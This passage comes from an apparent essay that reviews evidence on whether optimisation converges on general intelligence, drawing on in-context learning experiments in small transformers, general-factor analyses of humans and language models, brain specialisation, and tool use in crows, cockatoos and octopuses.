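where *X* and *y* collect the inputs and targets so far. Suppose there is only one weight, the training tasks had weights of 1 and 3, and a new task has a weight of 2.2. After enough examples, the memorising method settles on 3, the nearest weight it knows, while ridge regression approaches 2.2.

The memorising method has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so one would expect training to favour it. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like this method and did poorly on new tasks. With more training tasks, it did better on new tasks than the memorising method could.

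The effect of extra data changed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks. With fewer tasks, more sequences from the same tasks moved the network towards memorising them and made it worse at new ones. When there were more tasks, the extra sequences moved it closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training error.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks for eight weights to 2¹⁶ for 32. The number of possible tasks grows much faster. If each weight could take ten values, there would be 10⁸ possible tasks with eight weights and 10³² with 32. The network therefore cannot be succeeding just because every new task is close to one in the training set.

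This supports the selection claim, since gradient descent found a compact general method even though stored answers would have scored better in training. But the method works only on linear regression problems of a fixed size.

### From scrambled digits to other images

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) had earlier tested generality across datasets in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They started with a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the images with a random linear transformation and shuffled the labels, so a scrambled 3 might be labelled 7. The transformer saw a series of labelled images from one task and had to label the next one.

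With few tasks, the network memorised them all and gained nothing from the examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it was facing, but this did not help on new tasks. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it learned new tasks from their examples. An ordinary classifier that saw one image at a time never switched from memorising tasks to learning new ones. The number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its size.

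A transformer trained only on scrambled digits was given 99 examples of each new task. It then labelled about 74% of digits and 62% of clothing pictures correctly. A network updated by gradient descent after each of the same examples reached 70% and 51%. On colour photographs from ten classes, the transformer reached only 19%, compared with 10% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to about 45% when Kirsch and colleagues first passed the photographs through a network already trained on other photographs. Learning hard problems from few examples therefore still required prior knowledge of the domain.

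How much information a network could carry forward from its examples predicted its performance better than its number of weights did. A general method needs memory for what it has learned so far, as well as many tasks to learn from.

The training runs also give evidence about the barrier discussed in the previous section, that a general method doesn't help until much of it is in place. In one typical run, the error hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Adding tasks made this plateau longer, and with too many tasks some runs were still stuck after 50,000 steps. When Kirsch and colleagues used the same label order for part of each batch, the plateau disappeared. The network first memorised the repeated labels and then learned the general method.

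Diverse training tasks can thus make a general solution more valuable but harder to find. An easy, repetitive task can help by providing an intermediate step that varied tasks lack. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that language contains many such tasks.

### Generated worlds

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes AdA, an agent that acts in a simulated three-dimensional world instead of labelling images. Each task combines a layout, a goal and rules about objects. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. In some tasks the rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, but its weights stay fixed during testing.

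The main agent trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks. Extra attempts improved its score on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, though the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

The team also compared this pool with one of 200 million tasks. Agents of the same size did better after training on the larger pool, and the larger of the two networks gained more. This suggests that larger networks are more prone to overfit a smaller pool. The comparison has only two pool sizes, both very large, so it cannot locate a threshold like the one in regression.

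Diversity was not enough by itself. Agents trained on randomly chosen tasks did much worse than agents whose training focused on tasks at the edge of their ability. AdA also failed at some tasks that people could solve. In one of them, the player must use one object as a tool to move another, a situation the Adaptive Agents Team describe as extremely rare in the generated worlds.

### Random programs as training data

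Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used the broadest set of tasks in these experiments, in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They trained networks to predict the output of randomly generated computer programs, hoping to approximate Solomonoff induction, which weights every program by its simplicity. Their programming language has only seven instructions but can express any computation. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed at most 256 symbols.

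Larger networks predicted better. All of them beat a baseline calculated from the program that generated each sequence, even though the networks never saw these programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues call this baseline loose. They then tested the networks on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers did slightly better on these tasks than they would have without training on the program-generated sequences, so some of what they had learned carried over. But transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols did badly on sequences of 1,024. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff induction.

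Later theory shows how large the gap could be. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose average loss over a whole sequence is within η bits of the ideal. On a task that makes up a fraction *w* of training, its total squared prediction error can be of the order of

$$\log\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}$$

The first term is the error of the ideal predictor, and the second is the error added by approximation. If an opening occurs in one training sequence in a million, and the network replaces its next 10,000 predictions after that opening with coin tosses, its average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits, even though the network is useless on those sequences. When tasks are weighted by how common they were in training, the average extra error is only of the order of η.

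A model can therefore score well on average across diverse data and still fail completely on rare tasks. AdA's difficulty with tools may be an example. Li and Teng use the result to argue for adding training data on important but rare kinds of task. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) includes a stronger negative result, by Sterkenburg, that no computable approximation of Solomonoff induction can have any of its optimality properties.

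### General only where training varied

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton and colleagues, 2020) suggests how the kind of variation might matter, as well as the amount. Hilton and colleagues studied a network that plays CoinRun, a simple platform game with automatically generated levels. They looked for interpretable features, which are patterns inside the network that a person can recognise as standing for something, such as a coin or an enemy. Their diversity hypothesis is that such features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is diverse enough at that level.

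In CoinRun, the arrangement of objects changes from level to level, so the hypothesis predicts recognisable features for objects. The player's overall strategy of heading right towards the coin hardly changes, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect such features for long-term plans. When Hilton and colleagues trained on more levels, the network did better on new levels and its features became easier to interpret, but they still regarded the hypothesis as far from proven.

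The experiments above suggest a similar limit on general ability, though this is different from having interpretable features. The regression tasks varied only in their weights, and the network generalised only across weights. The digit tasks varied in pixels and labels, which helped with clothing but much less with photographs. Even billions of training tasks can create no training pressure to learn about a feature that is the same in all of them.

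### In-context learning that fades

Most of these early experiments tested networks after a fixed amount of training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that much longer training can make a network lose the general method it had learned.

Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences of eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth that it had to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. But each of the 1,600 characters also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead. To find out which strategy it used, they gave the characters new labels at random in each test sequence. The network could then do better than chance only by using the examples.

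In-context learning appeared, reached a peak and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so the decline had not yet begun. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps. Making the network deeper did not prevent the decline. With 12,800 characters instead of 1,600, in-context learning reached a higher peak and faded more slowly. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop the fading.

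Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, traced how a hybrid strategy replaced in-context learning inside a two-layer network. With this strategy, the network recalled the character's label from training but needed that label to appear somewhere in the input. Both strategies used nearly the same second layer, and the switch took place in the first. As the hybrid slowly developed, it helped in-context learning form before replacing it.

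In-context learning persisted when one of the labelled pictures was identical to the picture to be labelled, rather than another drawing of the same character. The exact match removed the hybrid strategy's long-run advantage. Small details of the data can therefore affect which method lasts.

### A trade between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and the fading as a trade-off. A memorising method fits the training tasks better, but it is more complex because it has to contain them all. If *N* is the number of training steps, the balance between the two methods is

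$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorising})}{P(\text{general})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K$$

Here Δ*L* is the memorising method's advantage in average loss on the training tasks, and Δ*K* is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants γ and α describe how quickly evidence from training accumulates. Early in training the penalty dominates, so the network uses the simpler, general method. As *N* grows, the better fit counts for more. The switch comes when the two terms are equal:

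$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{\Delta K}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

More tasks increase Δ*K*, because there is more to store. They also reduce Δ*L*, because a large sample of tasks resembles the full range it comes from. Both changes delay the switch. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of Δ*K* to Δ*L* would make the general method last four times as long.

Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each method's complexity by compressing its code and data, and fitted the formula's three constants to the behaviour of small transformers. The formula then closely matched the networks' predictions in linear regression, classification and guessing the mix of balls in an urn. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula represents as a smaller penalty on complexity. The account is less certain where more than two methods compete, because Wurgaft and colleagues chose tasks in which two methods explain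 nearly all the behaviour.

Raventós and colleagues extended some of their runs to two million steps and found that networks above the threshold kept moving towards the general method. In the urn task, however, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks slowly drifted back towards memorising even with many tasks, which challenges the idea of a permanent threshold.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) supports a real threshold. In its setting, the time the network needed to memorise the tasks grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − *K*)², where *K* is the number of tasks. Going from 5,000 tasks to 6,000 would therefore make the general method last four times as long, and with more than about 7,000 tasks the network would never memorise them. The threshold is a hypothesis based on extrapolation, and the figure of 7,000 applies only to that setting.

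Two theoretical papers are closer to the view that generality is a stage. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses networks that learn from artificial documents with a known set of topics. Above a threshold of diversity, in-context learning comes first, but a specialised solution eventually replaces it. In-context learning lasts longer when there are more topics. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) calls this fading of in-context learning a form of underfitting. It shows that the general solution is approximately the memorising solution without its finer details, so a network passes close to the general solution on its way to memorising the tasks.

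The conditions that favour each outcome are now fairly clear, at least for small networks:

| Condition | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More distinct tasks | Favours the general method and delays its replacement, but can make it slower to find | Kirsch and colleagues; Wurgaft and colleagues |
| Longer training on the same tasks | Favours memorising when tasks are few; disputed when they are many | Raventós and colleagues; Wurgaft and colleagues |
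| A larger network | Necessary up to a point, then makes memorising easier | Kirsch and colleagues; Wurgaft and colleagues |
| A penalty on large weights | Lowers the threshold, at some cost in accuracy, and may prevent fading | Raventós and colleagues; Singh and colleagues (2023) |
| Some items far more common than others | Delays the peak and the fading if moderate; prevents in-context learning if extreme | Singh and colleagues (2023) |

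The convergence argument again depends most on whether new tasks keep arriving. If every training sequence brings a new task, there is no fixed list to memorise, and the general method also has the lowest training loss. If the list is fixed, a network with enough capacity and training time can always lower its loss further by memorising it. The general method may then last for a very long time without being where training ends up. Limits on capacity or training time help the argument because they make the list harder to memorise.

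### From toy tasks to text

A popular version of the convergence claim is that a language model which learns to predict a large and diverse enough body of text will converge on general intelligence. Text appears to meet several of the conditions above. It contains many tasks, some of them easy and repetitive, and people keep writing about new ones. In-context learning also appeared in GPT-3 without being deliberately trained. The experiments on small networks help explain this by showing that prediction alone can produce a method that works on tasks outside the training set.

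These experiments do not show how much text is enough. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to divide a body of text into tasks and measure their diversity. Without such a measure, we cannot tell which side of a threshold a language model is on. Simply adding text may not help, because below the threshold in their experiment, more data from the same tasks worsened performance on new tasks.

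*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes several definitions of diversity that researchers use even in simple settings. Defining it as the number of tasks is useful for studying the change from memorising to generalising. Mixing different kinds of function can speed up learning, and drawing tasks from a wider range helps with tasks outside that range. A body of text could be diverse in one of these ways but not another. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), tasks with more input dimensions need more diversity for comparable performance.

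The toy experiments also use a much weaker notion of an unseen task, since each new regression problem has the same form as the training problems and comes from the same distribution. General intelligence, in the sense used here, includes unfamiliar domains. Kirsch and colleagues' tests on clothing and photographs come closer to testing this, and performance fell as the images became less like digits. Li and Teng's result is a further reason for caution about language models, because a low average loss on text guarantees little about performance on tasks that rarely appear in it.

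It is also unclear whether fading matters in practice. Singh and colleagues saw it when they replaced the pictures with word representations from a language model, but the task was still artificial. They warn that fading could affect small language models, which developers often train for a long time, sometimes on repeated text. A model trained only once on most of its text has much less chance to memorise it.

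Later work explains the early results better but does not extend them to language models. The 2026 studies above present theories or experiments in artificial settings, and none varies the number of tasks in a large language model's training text. The review *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) also describes the evidence on training diversity as covering narrower settings than in-context learning in general.

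A direct test would keep the amount of text constant, vary how many kinds of problem it contains, and reserve some kinds for testing only. It would also have to run long enough to show whether any general ability lasts.

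## Is general intelligence one mechanism or many narrow ones?

The small transformers trained on many regression tasks came to approximate a single formula, which works on every regression problem of the same size. A solver that has to handle language, physics and social life might also use one method for everything, or it might be a collection of narrow methods. DragonGod describes both possibilities in *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*.

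According to the compact hypothesis, some algorithms are efficient across real-world problems without being built from narrower ones. According to the ensemble hypothesis, general algorithms of this kind either do not exist or are hopelessly inefficient, so a general system has to select, generate and combine narrow solvers. "Compact" here means "not composite", which is different from having a short description. AIXI has a short definition, but DragonGod does not count it as compact.

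The hypotheses imply different amounts of transfer between domains. If one algorithm does all the predicting, a system that gets better at predicting the weather should also get better at predicting share prices and elections. If each domain has its own solver, progress in one domain does little to improve the others.

One commenter objected that this leaves out a third possibility, a general learner that builds narrow solvers as it needs them instead of applying one process to everything or relying on a fixed stock of solvers. DragonGod replied that the ensemble hypothesis had always referred to this kind of learner, because a fixed stock could never cover the huge number of possible problems. General-purpose search, which works out new heuristics for each problem, would also fit this description.

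A learner that builds solvers should show a mixed pattern of transfer. Improving its chess solver helps only with chess, while improving how it builds solvers makes every new domain quicker to learn. DragonGod points out that the latter does not automatically improve accuracy in domains the system already knows. The commenter added that even a system with a single process needs specific knowledge. Much of chess skill is knowledge of particular arrangements of pieces, which is useless in Go whatever mechanism the player has. So a lack of transfer from chess to Go is only weak evidence against a compact mechanism.

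### Faces, infants and the visual cortex

DragonGod thinks the human brain looks more like an ensemble of narrow mechanisms than a single general one. The brain inherits circuits for vision, movement and speech, and practice seems to build new ones for skills such as typing or playing the piano. Most of the detailed evidence in the post is about vision.

Damage to one part of the visual cortex can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, a condition called prosopagnosia. The reverse also occurs, though very rarely. In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described a man who recognised faces normally but had great difficulty with objects and printed words. His case suggests that prosopagnosia doesn't occur simply because faces are harder to recognise than objects. DragonGod adds that children adapt to such damage much better than adults. However, in 2000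 Martha Farah and colleagues described a boy who suffered brain damage at one day old and still could not recognise faces at sixteen.

But specialised circuits need not be fixed in advance. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues found in 2017 that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face-selective regions. A learner that builds narrow solvers from experience could produce such regions.

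The post's second piece of evidence is perceptual narrowing. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they distinguish human faces better. In a similar study, white infants recognised faces from four racial groups at three months but only those from their own group at nine months. DragonGod argues that a fully general algorithm for recognising faces would not narrow like this.

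Later experiments suggest that the narrowing depends on what infants see. Olivier Pascalis and colleagues found in 2005 that babies who regularly looked at pictures of monkey faces between six and nine months could still tell monkey faces apart at nine months. The effect can even reverse during childhood. In another 2005 study, Korean adults whom French families had adopted as children recognised white faces better than Asian ones. The post therefore overstates the effect by calling it a loss of ability. A general learner with limited capacity would also adjust to the faces around it, much as the networks in the previous section generalised only where their training varied.

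DragonGod also gives evidence for the other side. In people born blind, the visual cortex responds to Braille and speech. This activity helps them read Braille, since Leonardo Cohen and colleagues showed in 1997 that magnetic pulses over the visual cortex made people blind from an early age misread it. The post also mentions experiments that rerouted the optic nerve in infant monkeys, but the best-known experiments of this kind used ferrets. Mriganka Sur's group redirected nerve fibres from the ferrets' eyes into the hearing pathway, and the auditory cortex came to process visual signals.

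These findings suggest that much of the cortex can learn whatever its inputs require. The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer disputed this in a 2023 review, *Against cortical reorganisation*. They argued that in the classic cases, injury or deprivation strengthens abilities that brain regions already had, rather than giving them new functions.

The combined evidence counts heavily against the brain using one undifferentiated process for everything. It does not show whether the brain is a fixed ensemble of narrow solvers or a learner that builds its own, and DragonGod suspects that humans do have some general machinery for abstraction, planning and learning new tasks. The evidence also does not show that a compact algorithm is impossible. DragonGod concedes that an ensemble may have evolved early, and that there may have been no series of small, useful steps from it to anything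 more compact.

### The case for a threshold

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis argues that general intelligence is all or nothing, starting with two analogies. A system either is Turing-complete or is not, and quite simple rules are enough to make it so. In probability theory, only one set of rules satisfies a few reasonable requirements on how to reason under uncertainty. So a capability can have a sharp boundary, and mathematics can dictate how it works.

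He then argues that human understanding has crossed a boundary of this kind. We can think about any mathematical object, and we can learn the separate rules of each level of description, such as chess moves and strategies, or traders and markets. Ruthenis concludes that if everything in the world has a mathematical description, humans can understand any system. Some systems are too complicated to hold in mind, but he regards this as a quantitative limit, which pen and paper can relax.

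In 2023, Ruthenis believed language models were still below the threshold. If you tell a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1, it can work out 3 + vulpnftj, although it has probably never seen that name. He suggests it does this by putting the new name into a ready-made template for variables, and that a vast hierarchy of such templates could account for everything else the model does. If so, the model would adapt only in ways that training had already prepared.

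The physicist David Deutsch describes similar thresholds in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and calls crossing one a "jump to universality". People improve a system piece by piece for some limited purpose, until one more small change makes it universal in its domain. A script with a separate sign for each word needs a new sign for every new word, whereas a script with signs for sounds can be used to write every word in the language, including new ones. Similarly, ten digits and a rule about their position can express any whole number. Deutsch argues that humans made such a jump in their ability to create explanations.

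This idea suits the convergence argument because the people who improved these systems were often not aiming at universality, and evolution and gradient descent could also reach it without aiming at it. But the examples do not show that this is likely. They also concern what a system can express or compute in principle, which can be far from solving problems in a reasonable time, as universal search shows.

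The same gap that weakened Hassabis's comparison of brains with Turing machines also weakens the claim that humans can understand anything. An engineer can write down every weight of a large neural network without knowing why it gave a particular answer. Ruthenis could reply that the engineer only lacks memory and time, but if understanding a system would take a million years, no human could do it in practice.

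One can also accept that universality is all or nothing and still expect abilities to improve gradually. A writing system that can spell every word is not immediately more useful than one that can spell 99% of them. Ruthenis accepts a version of this. He notes that our species spent thousands of years hunting and gathering after brains had reached their modern size. He thinks a newly formed general component in an AI might at first have little computing power and often be overridden by learned heuristics, so tests of behaviour could easily miss it. This makes the threshold claim hard to refute, because a system that has just crossed the threshold may perform no better than one that has not.

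*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) treats generality as a matter of degree. A system is general to the extent that it does about equally well across a wide range of tasks. This separates generality from ability, since a system that fails at everything is as general as one that succeeds at everything. Generality is difficult to measure because the spread of scores depends on their size. Doubling scores of 3, 3, 2 and 3 to 6, 6, 4 and 6 increases the spread, although the profile stays the same. Researchers therefore often look at a population of systems and ask whether those that do well on one task also do well on others.

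### What the general factor measures

Psychologists have asked this question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports an average correlation between such tests of about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Factor analysis, a method for finding hidden variables that would account for a set of correlations, usually gives one large factor, called *g*, which explains about 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores.

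Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. If every pair among *k* tests has the same positive correlation *r*, the share of the variation that this first component explains is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

If twelve tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 54% of the variance. A high percentage therefore mostly reflects strong correlations between the tests, and is not evidence of why they are correlated.

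*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (David Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes *g* as a statistical regularity from *g* as a single capacity that causes the regularity. It cites several theories that accept the regularity but reject the single cause.

The oldest is by Godfrey Thomson, who published it in 1916. Suppose that the mind has many small, independent components, and each test uses a random selection of them. If one test uses a fraction $p_1$ of the components and another uses $p_2$, and every component counts equally, the expected overlap gives a correlation of

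$$r = \sqrt{p_1 p_2}$$

When each test uses half of the components, the correlation between tests is 0.5, close to the human figure. A given component has one chance in 4,096 of being in all twelve tests. Even with 1,000 components, probably none would be in every test, yet the analysis would still produce a strong general factor.

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities reinforce each other as they grow. A child with a larger vocabulary, for example, may learn more from a mathematics lesson. In their model, each ability $x_i$ eventually settles at

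$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

where $K_i$ is the level the ability would reach alone and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability *j* helps it. Take two abilities whose $K$ values are independent and vary equally from person to person, and let $M$ be 0.5 in both directions. Then $x_1$ is proportional to $K_1 + K_2/2$, and $x_2$ to $K_2 + K_1/2$. Their correlation is 0.8, although the abilities began with nothing in common.

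A general factor also describes the differences within a population rather than the workings of any one member. Newer laptops tend to have faster processors, larger disks and better screens, so tests of these parts would share a strong general factor even though the parts are separate. Conversely, if everyone had an identical general mechanism, it would create no differences and therefore no factor. In Spearman's data, the correlations between tests varied with the population, averaging 0.78 in a group with low ability and 0.47 in a group with normal ability. Researchers still dispute that pattern, and Hernández-Orallo did not find it in either of two populations of artificial agents.

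### The general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac applied the same analysis to 591 language models and 12 tests, after removing thousands of near-duplicate models. Their results all pointed to a strong general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Others have since repeated the analysis with newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used scores from a public leaderboard, while *AGC-Bench* (2026) measured creativity. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compared a few systems on a very large number of metrics. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, analysed the data behind the organisation's index of AI capabilities.

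| Study | Systems | Tests | Variation explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66%, as Krakauer reports it |
| Epoch AI | not stated | 39 in the index | about half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |
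| *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* | 14 | 950 | 80% |

The percentages come from different methods and sets of tests, so small differences between them mean little. Most are well above the human figure. The average correlation in Zhu's data was 0.79. With that value, the formula above gives 81%, close to the reported share.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. When Zhu made a similar adjustment, the first factor's share of the tests' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no change. Release date therefore probably strengthens the general factor without fully accounting for it.

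Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed 19 reasoning tasks and found a factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation and rose with model size. He proposes correcting for this by including size in the statistical model. But his results also changed when he rescaled the scores to stretch the differences near 0 and 100%. Without size in the statistical model, the two largest factors then accounted for 41% and 37%. When Zhu tried the same kind of rescaling on other data, the first factor became even more dominant. The number of abilities an analysis finds therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

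Removing the general factor leaves smaller patterns. In Krakauer's data, scores on advanced mathematics and graduate-level science still correlate, as do scores on coding and school arithmetic. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models and settled on a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Zhu found that several factors predicted scores on a held-out benchmark slightly better than a single index did, although this advantage disappeared with another family of prediction methods. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* describes what remains beyond the general factor as real but spread across many small components.

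Krakauer also reports that the general factor's share fell from 92% to 64% on four tests when models trained to reason at length appeared in late 2024. The 64% figure comes from only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a change. Zhu's data from July 2026 still have one dominant factor.

Epoch AI explains that none of this settles the matter, because benchmark scores would look much the same in what it calls a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on superficially unrelated tasks. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that do everything.

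Epoch AI's own data contain some evidence for the contingent world. Models score high on the second component if they are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on that kind of work. Epoch AI considers this evidence weak because the component was barely distinguishable from noise.

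### Experiments that could separate the hypotheses

Correlations fit both hypotheses, so a better test would change one thing and measure the effects. Researchers could train a model further in one domain, then measure its accuracy in unrelated domains it already knew and the number of examples it needs to learn a new one. If the model uses a single shared algorithm, both should improve. If it builds narrow solvers, the extra training might make new domains easier to learn without changing its accuracy in familiar ones. If it is a fixed ensemble of narrow solvers, neither should improve.

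It is hard to choose domains that are really unrelated. Thomson's theory also predicts some transfer between any two tasks that share components, so a modest gain in another domain would be consistent with an ensemble with reusable parts. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not been trained on, to see whether their scores still follow the general dimension. It adds that outsiders do not know what the models were trained on, so it is hard to tell what is unusual for them.

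Disabling parts of a network would provide evidence similar to that from brain damage. If disabling different parts caused separate, narrow failures, that would favour many narrow mechanisms. If disabling one part caused failure on every task, the result would be harder to interpret, because that part might do something basic that every task requires, such as reading the input, just as a person must be awake to pass any mental test.

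The threshold view would gain support if the range of unfamiliar problems a model could learn widened abruptly during training. A steady widening would favour the view that generality comes in degrees, though Ruthenis could still argue that a general component had formed earlier and its effects had taken time to show.

### Whether an ensemble would count

A system that builds a good narrow solver for each new problem meets the working definition of general intelligence, just as a compact algorithm would. A fixed set of narrow solvers does not meet the definition, however many domains it covers, because it cannot learn unfamiliar domains.

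Two optimisation processes could therefore converge on general intelligence without converging on the same design. They might produce quite different sets of narrow solvers that handle an equally wide range of new problems. In the earlier break-even formula, *G* would be the resources needed for the machinery that builds solvers, and *g* the resources needed to build each one. *g* must still be smaller than the resources needed to make a specialist from scratch.

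In Epoch AI's contingent world, that condition fails because developers do separate work for each ability, so *g* is no lower than the cost of a specialist. They could still produce a model that does everything their customers ask for, but its breadth would grow only as long as they paid to add abilities.

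## Did biological evolution converge on general intelligence?

Natural selection has acted on organisms facing an enormous variety of problems for more than three billion years, and most of the organisms it has produced are not general problem solvers. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites estimates of 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ living prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus) and about 10¹⁹ insects. There are fewer than 10¹⁰ humans, and before agriculture there were fewer than ten million. Bacteria have no neurons, and a fruit fly has about 100,000.

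Bacteria can handle some variety without learning. The gut bacterium *E. coli* carries genes for digesting several sugars. It switches on the ones for lactose when lactose is present and its preferred sugar, glucose, has run out. This is a small set of stored responses with a cue for each, and it works well.

The claim that optimisation converges on general intelligence is defensible only for optimisers that face diverse problems under limited resources. Bacteria are a counterexample to the broader claim that selection turns every lineage into a general problem solver. To test the narrower claim, we need to know which lineages became flexible problem solvers, whether they did so independently, and what their circumstances had in common.

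### Crows, cockatoos and octopuses

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Our lineage split from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom point out that complex learning, memory and tool use nevertheless appeared in all these lineages.

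The best-known experiment involved Betty, a New Caledonian crow. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik put a small bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube and gave two crows a straight wire and a hooked one. When the other crow took the hook, Betty bent the straight wire into a hook and pulled up the bucket. She did this again in nine of ten later trials. But Christian Rutz and colleagues reported in 2016 that wild New Caledonian crows also bend their twig tools, so Betty may have adapted an existing habit rather than invented a new method.

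In 2013, Alice Auersperg and colleagues gave Goffin's cockatoos, a species of parrot, a task for which the birds were unlikely to have a ready-made habit. A nut lay behind five different locks, each of which blocked the next. The bird had to remove a pin, a screw and a bolt, then turn a wheel and slide a latch. One cockatoo opened all five in less than two hours without help. When the researchers later removed some locks or changed their order, experienced birds mostly adjusted instead of repeating the old sequence.

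Octopuses use tools too. Some carry halves of coconut shells across the seabed and later assemble them into a shelter.

These cases are good evidence that flexible learning is not extremely hard to evolve from an early nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom caution that an octopus's brain might use methods that cannot be extended to human-level problems, and that the shared ancestor may have had some rare and useful feature. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Neurons themselves could have been very unlikely to evolve.

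### Is there a general ability in animals?

A crow that makes hooks might still be a specialist in making tools. Researchers can test for a broader ability by giving many animals of one species a set of unrelated tests and checking whether the same individuals do well on all of them, as tends to happen with people. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of such a general factor in monkeys and apes, mice, dogs and some birds. This factor typically accounts for around 40% of the variation in performance. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, looked for it in cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, looked for it in pigeons, whose performance researchers can easily compare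 with that of primates.

In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed this work and judged it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, although the factor still needed validation. They describe the mind as a mixture of two kinds of narrow skill. Some develop automatically and have fixed content, while others are learned and become automatic with practice. The second kind resembles the solvers described in the previous section, which a general learner builds. They also argue that social learning matters, because a young animal that can learn skills from others benefits more from its brain.

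The review drew many objections. *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a trait, so it does not justify conclusions about how minds work or evolved. *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (Arden and Zietsch, 2017) also questions ranking species by cognitive ability. *Of mice and men, nature and nurture, and a few red herrings* (Hauser, 2017) objects to the choice between modular and general minds, since a mind can be both and a modular system can be flexible.

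The evidence is also thin. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that many of these experiments tested fewer than 20 animals. Three earlier studies each reported 15 correlations between tasks, of which 6, 8 and 12 were below 0.25. *A Modular Mind?* describes an experiment in which a single factor could not account for chimpanzees' performance across 15 physical and social tasks.

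Shuker and colleagues are right about the inference, because a general factor in animals has the same limits as the human one. The cockatoos' response to rearranged locks is more direct evidence of flexibility, but only for one type of problem.

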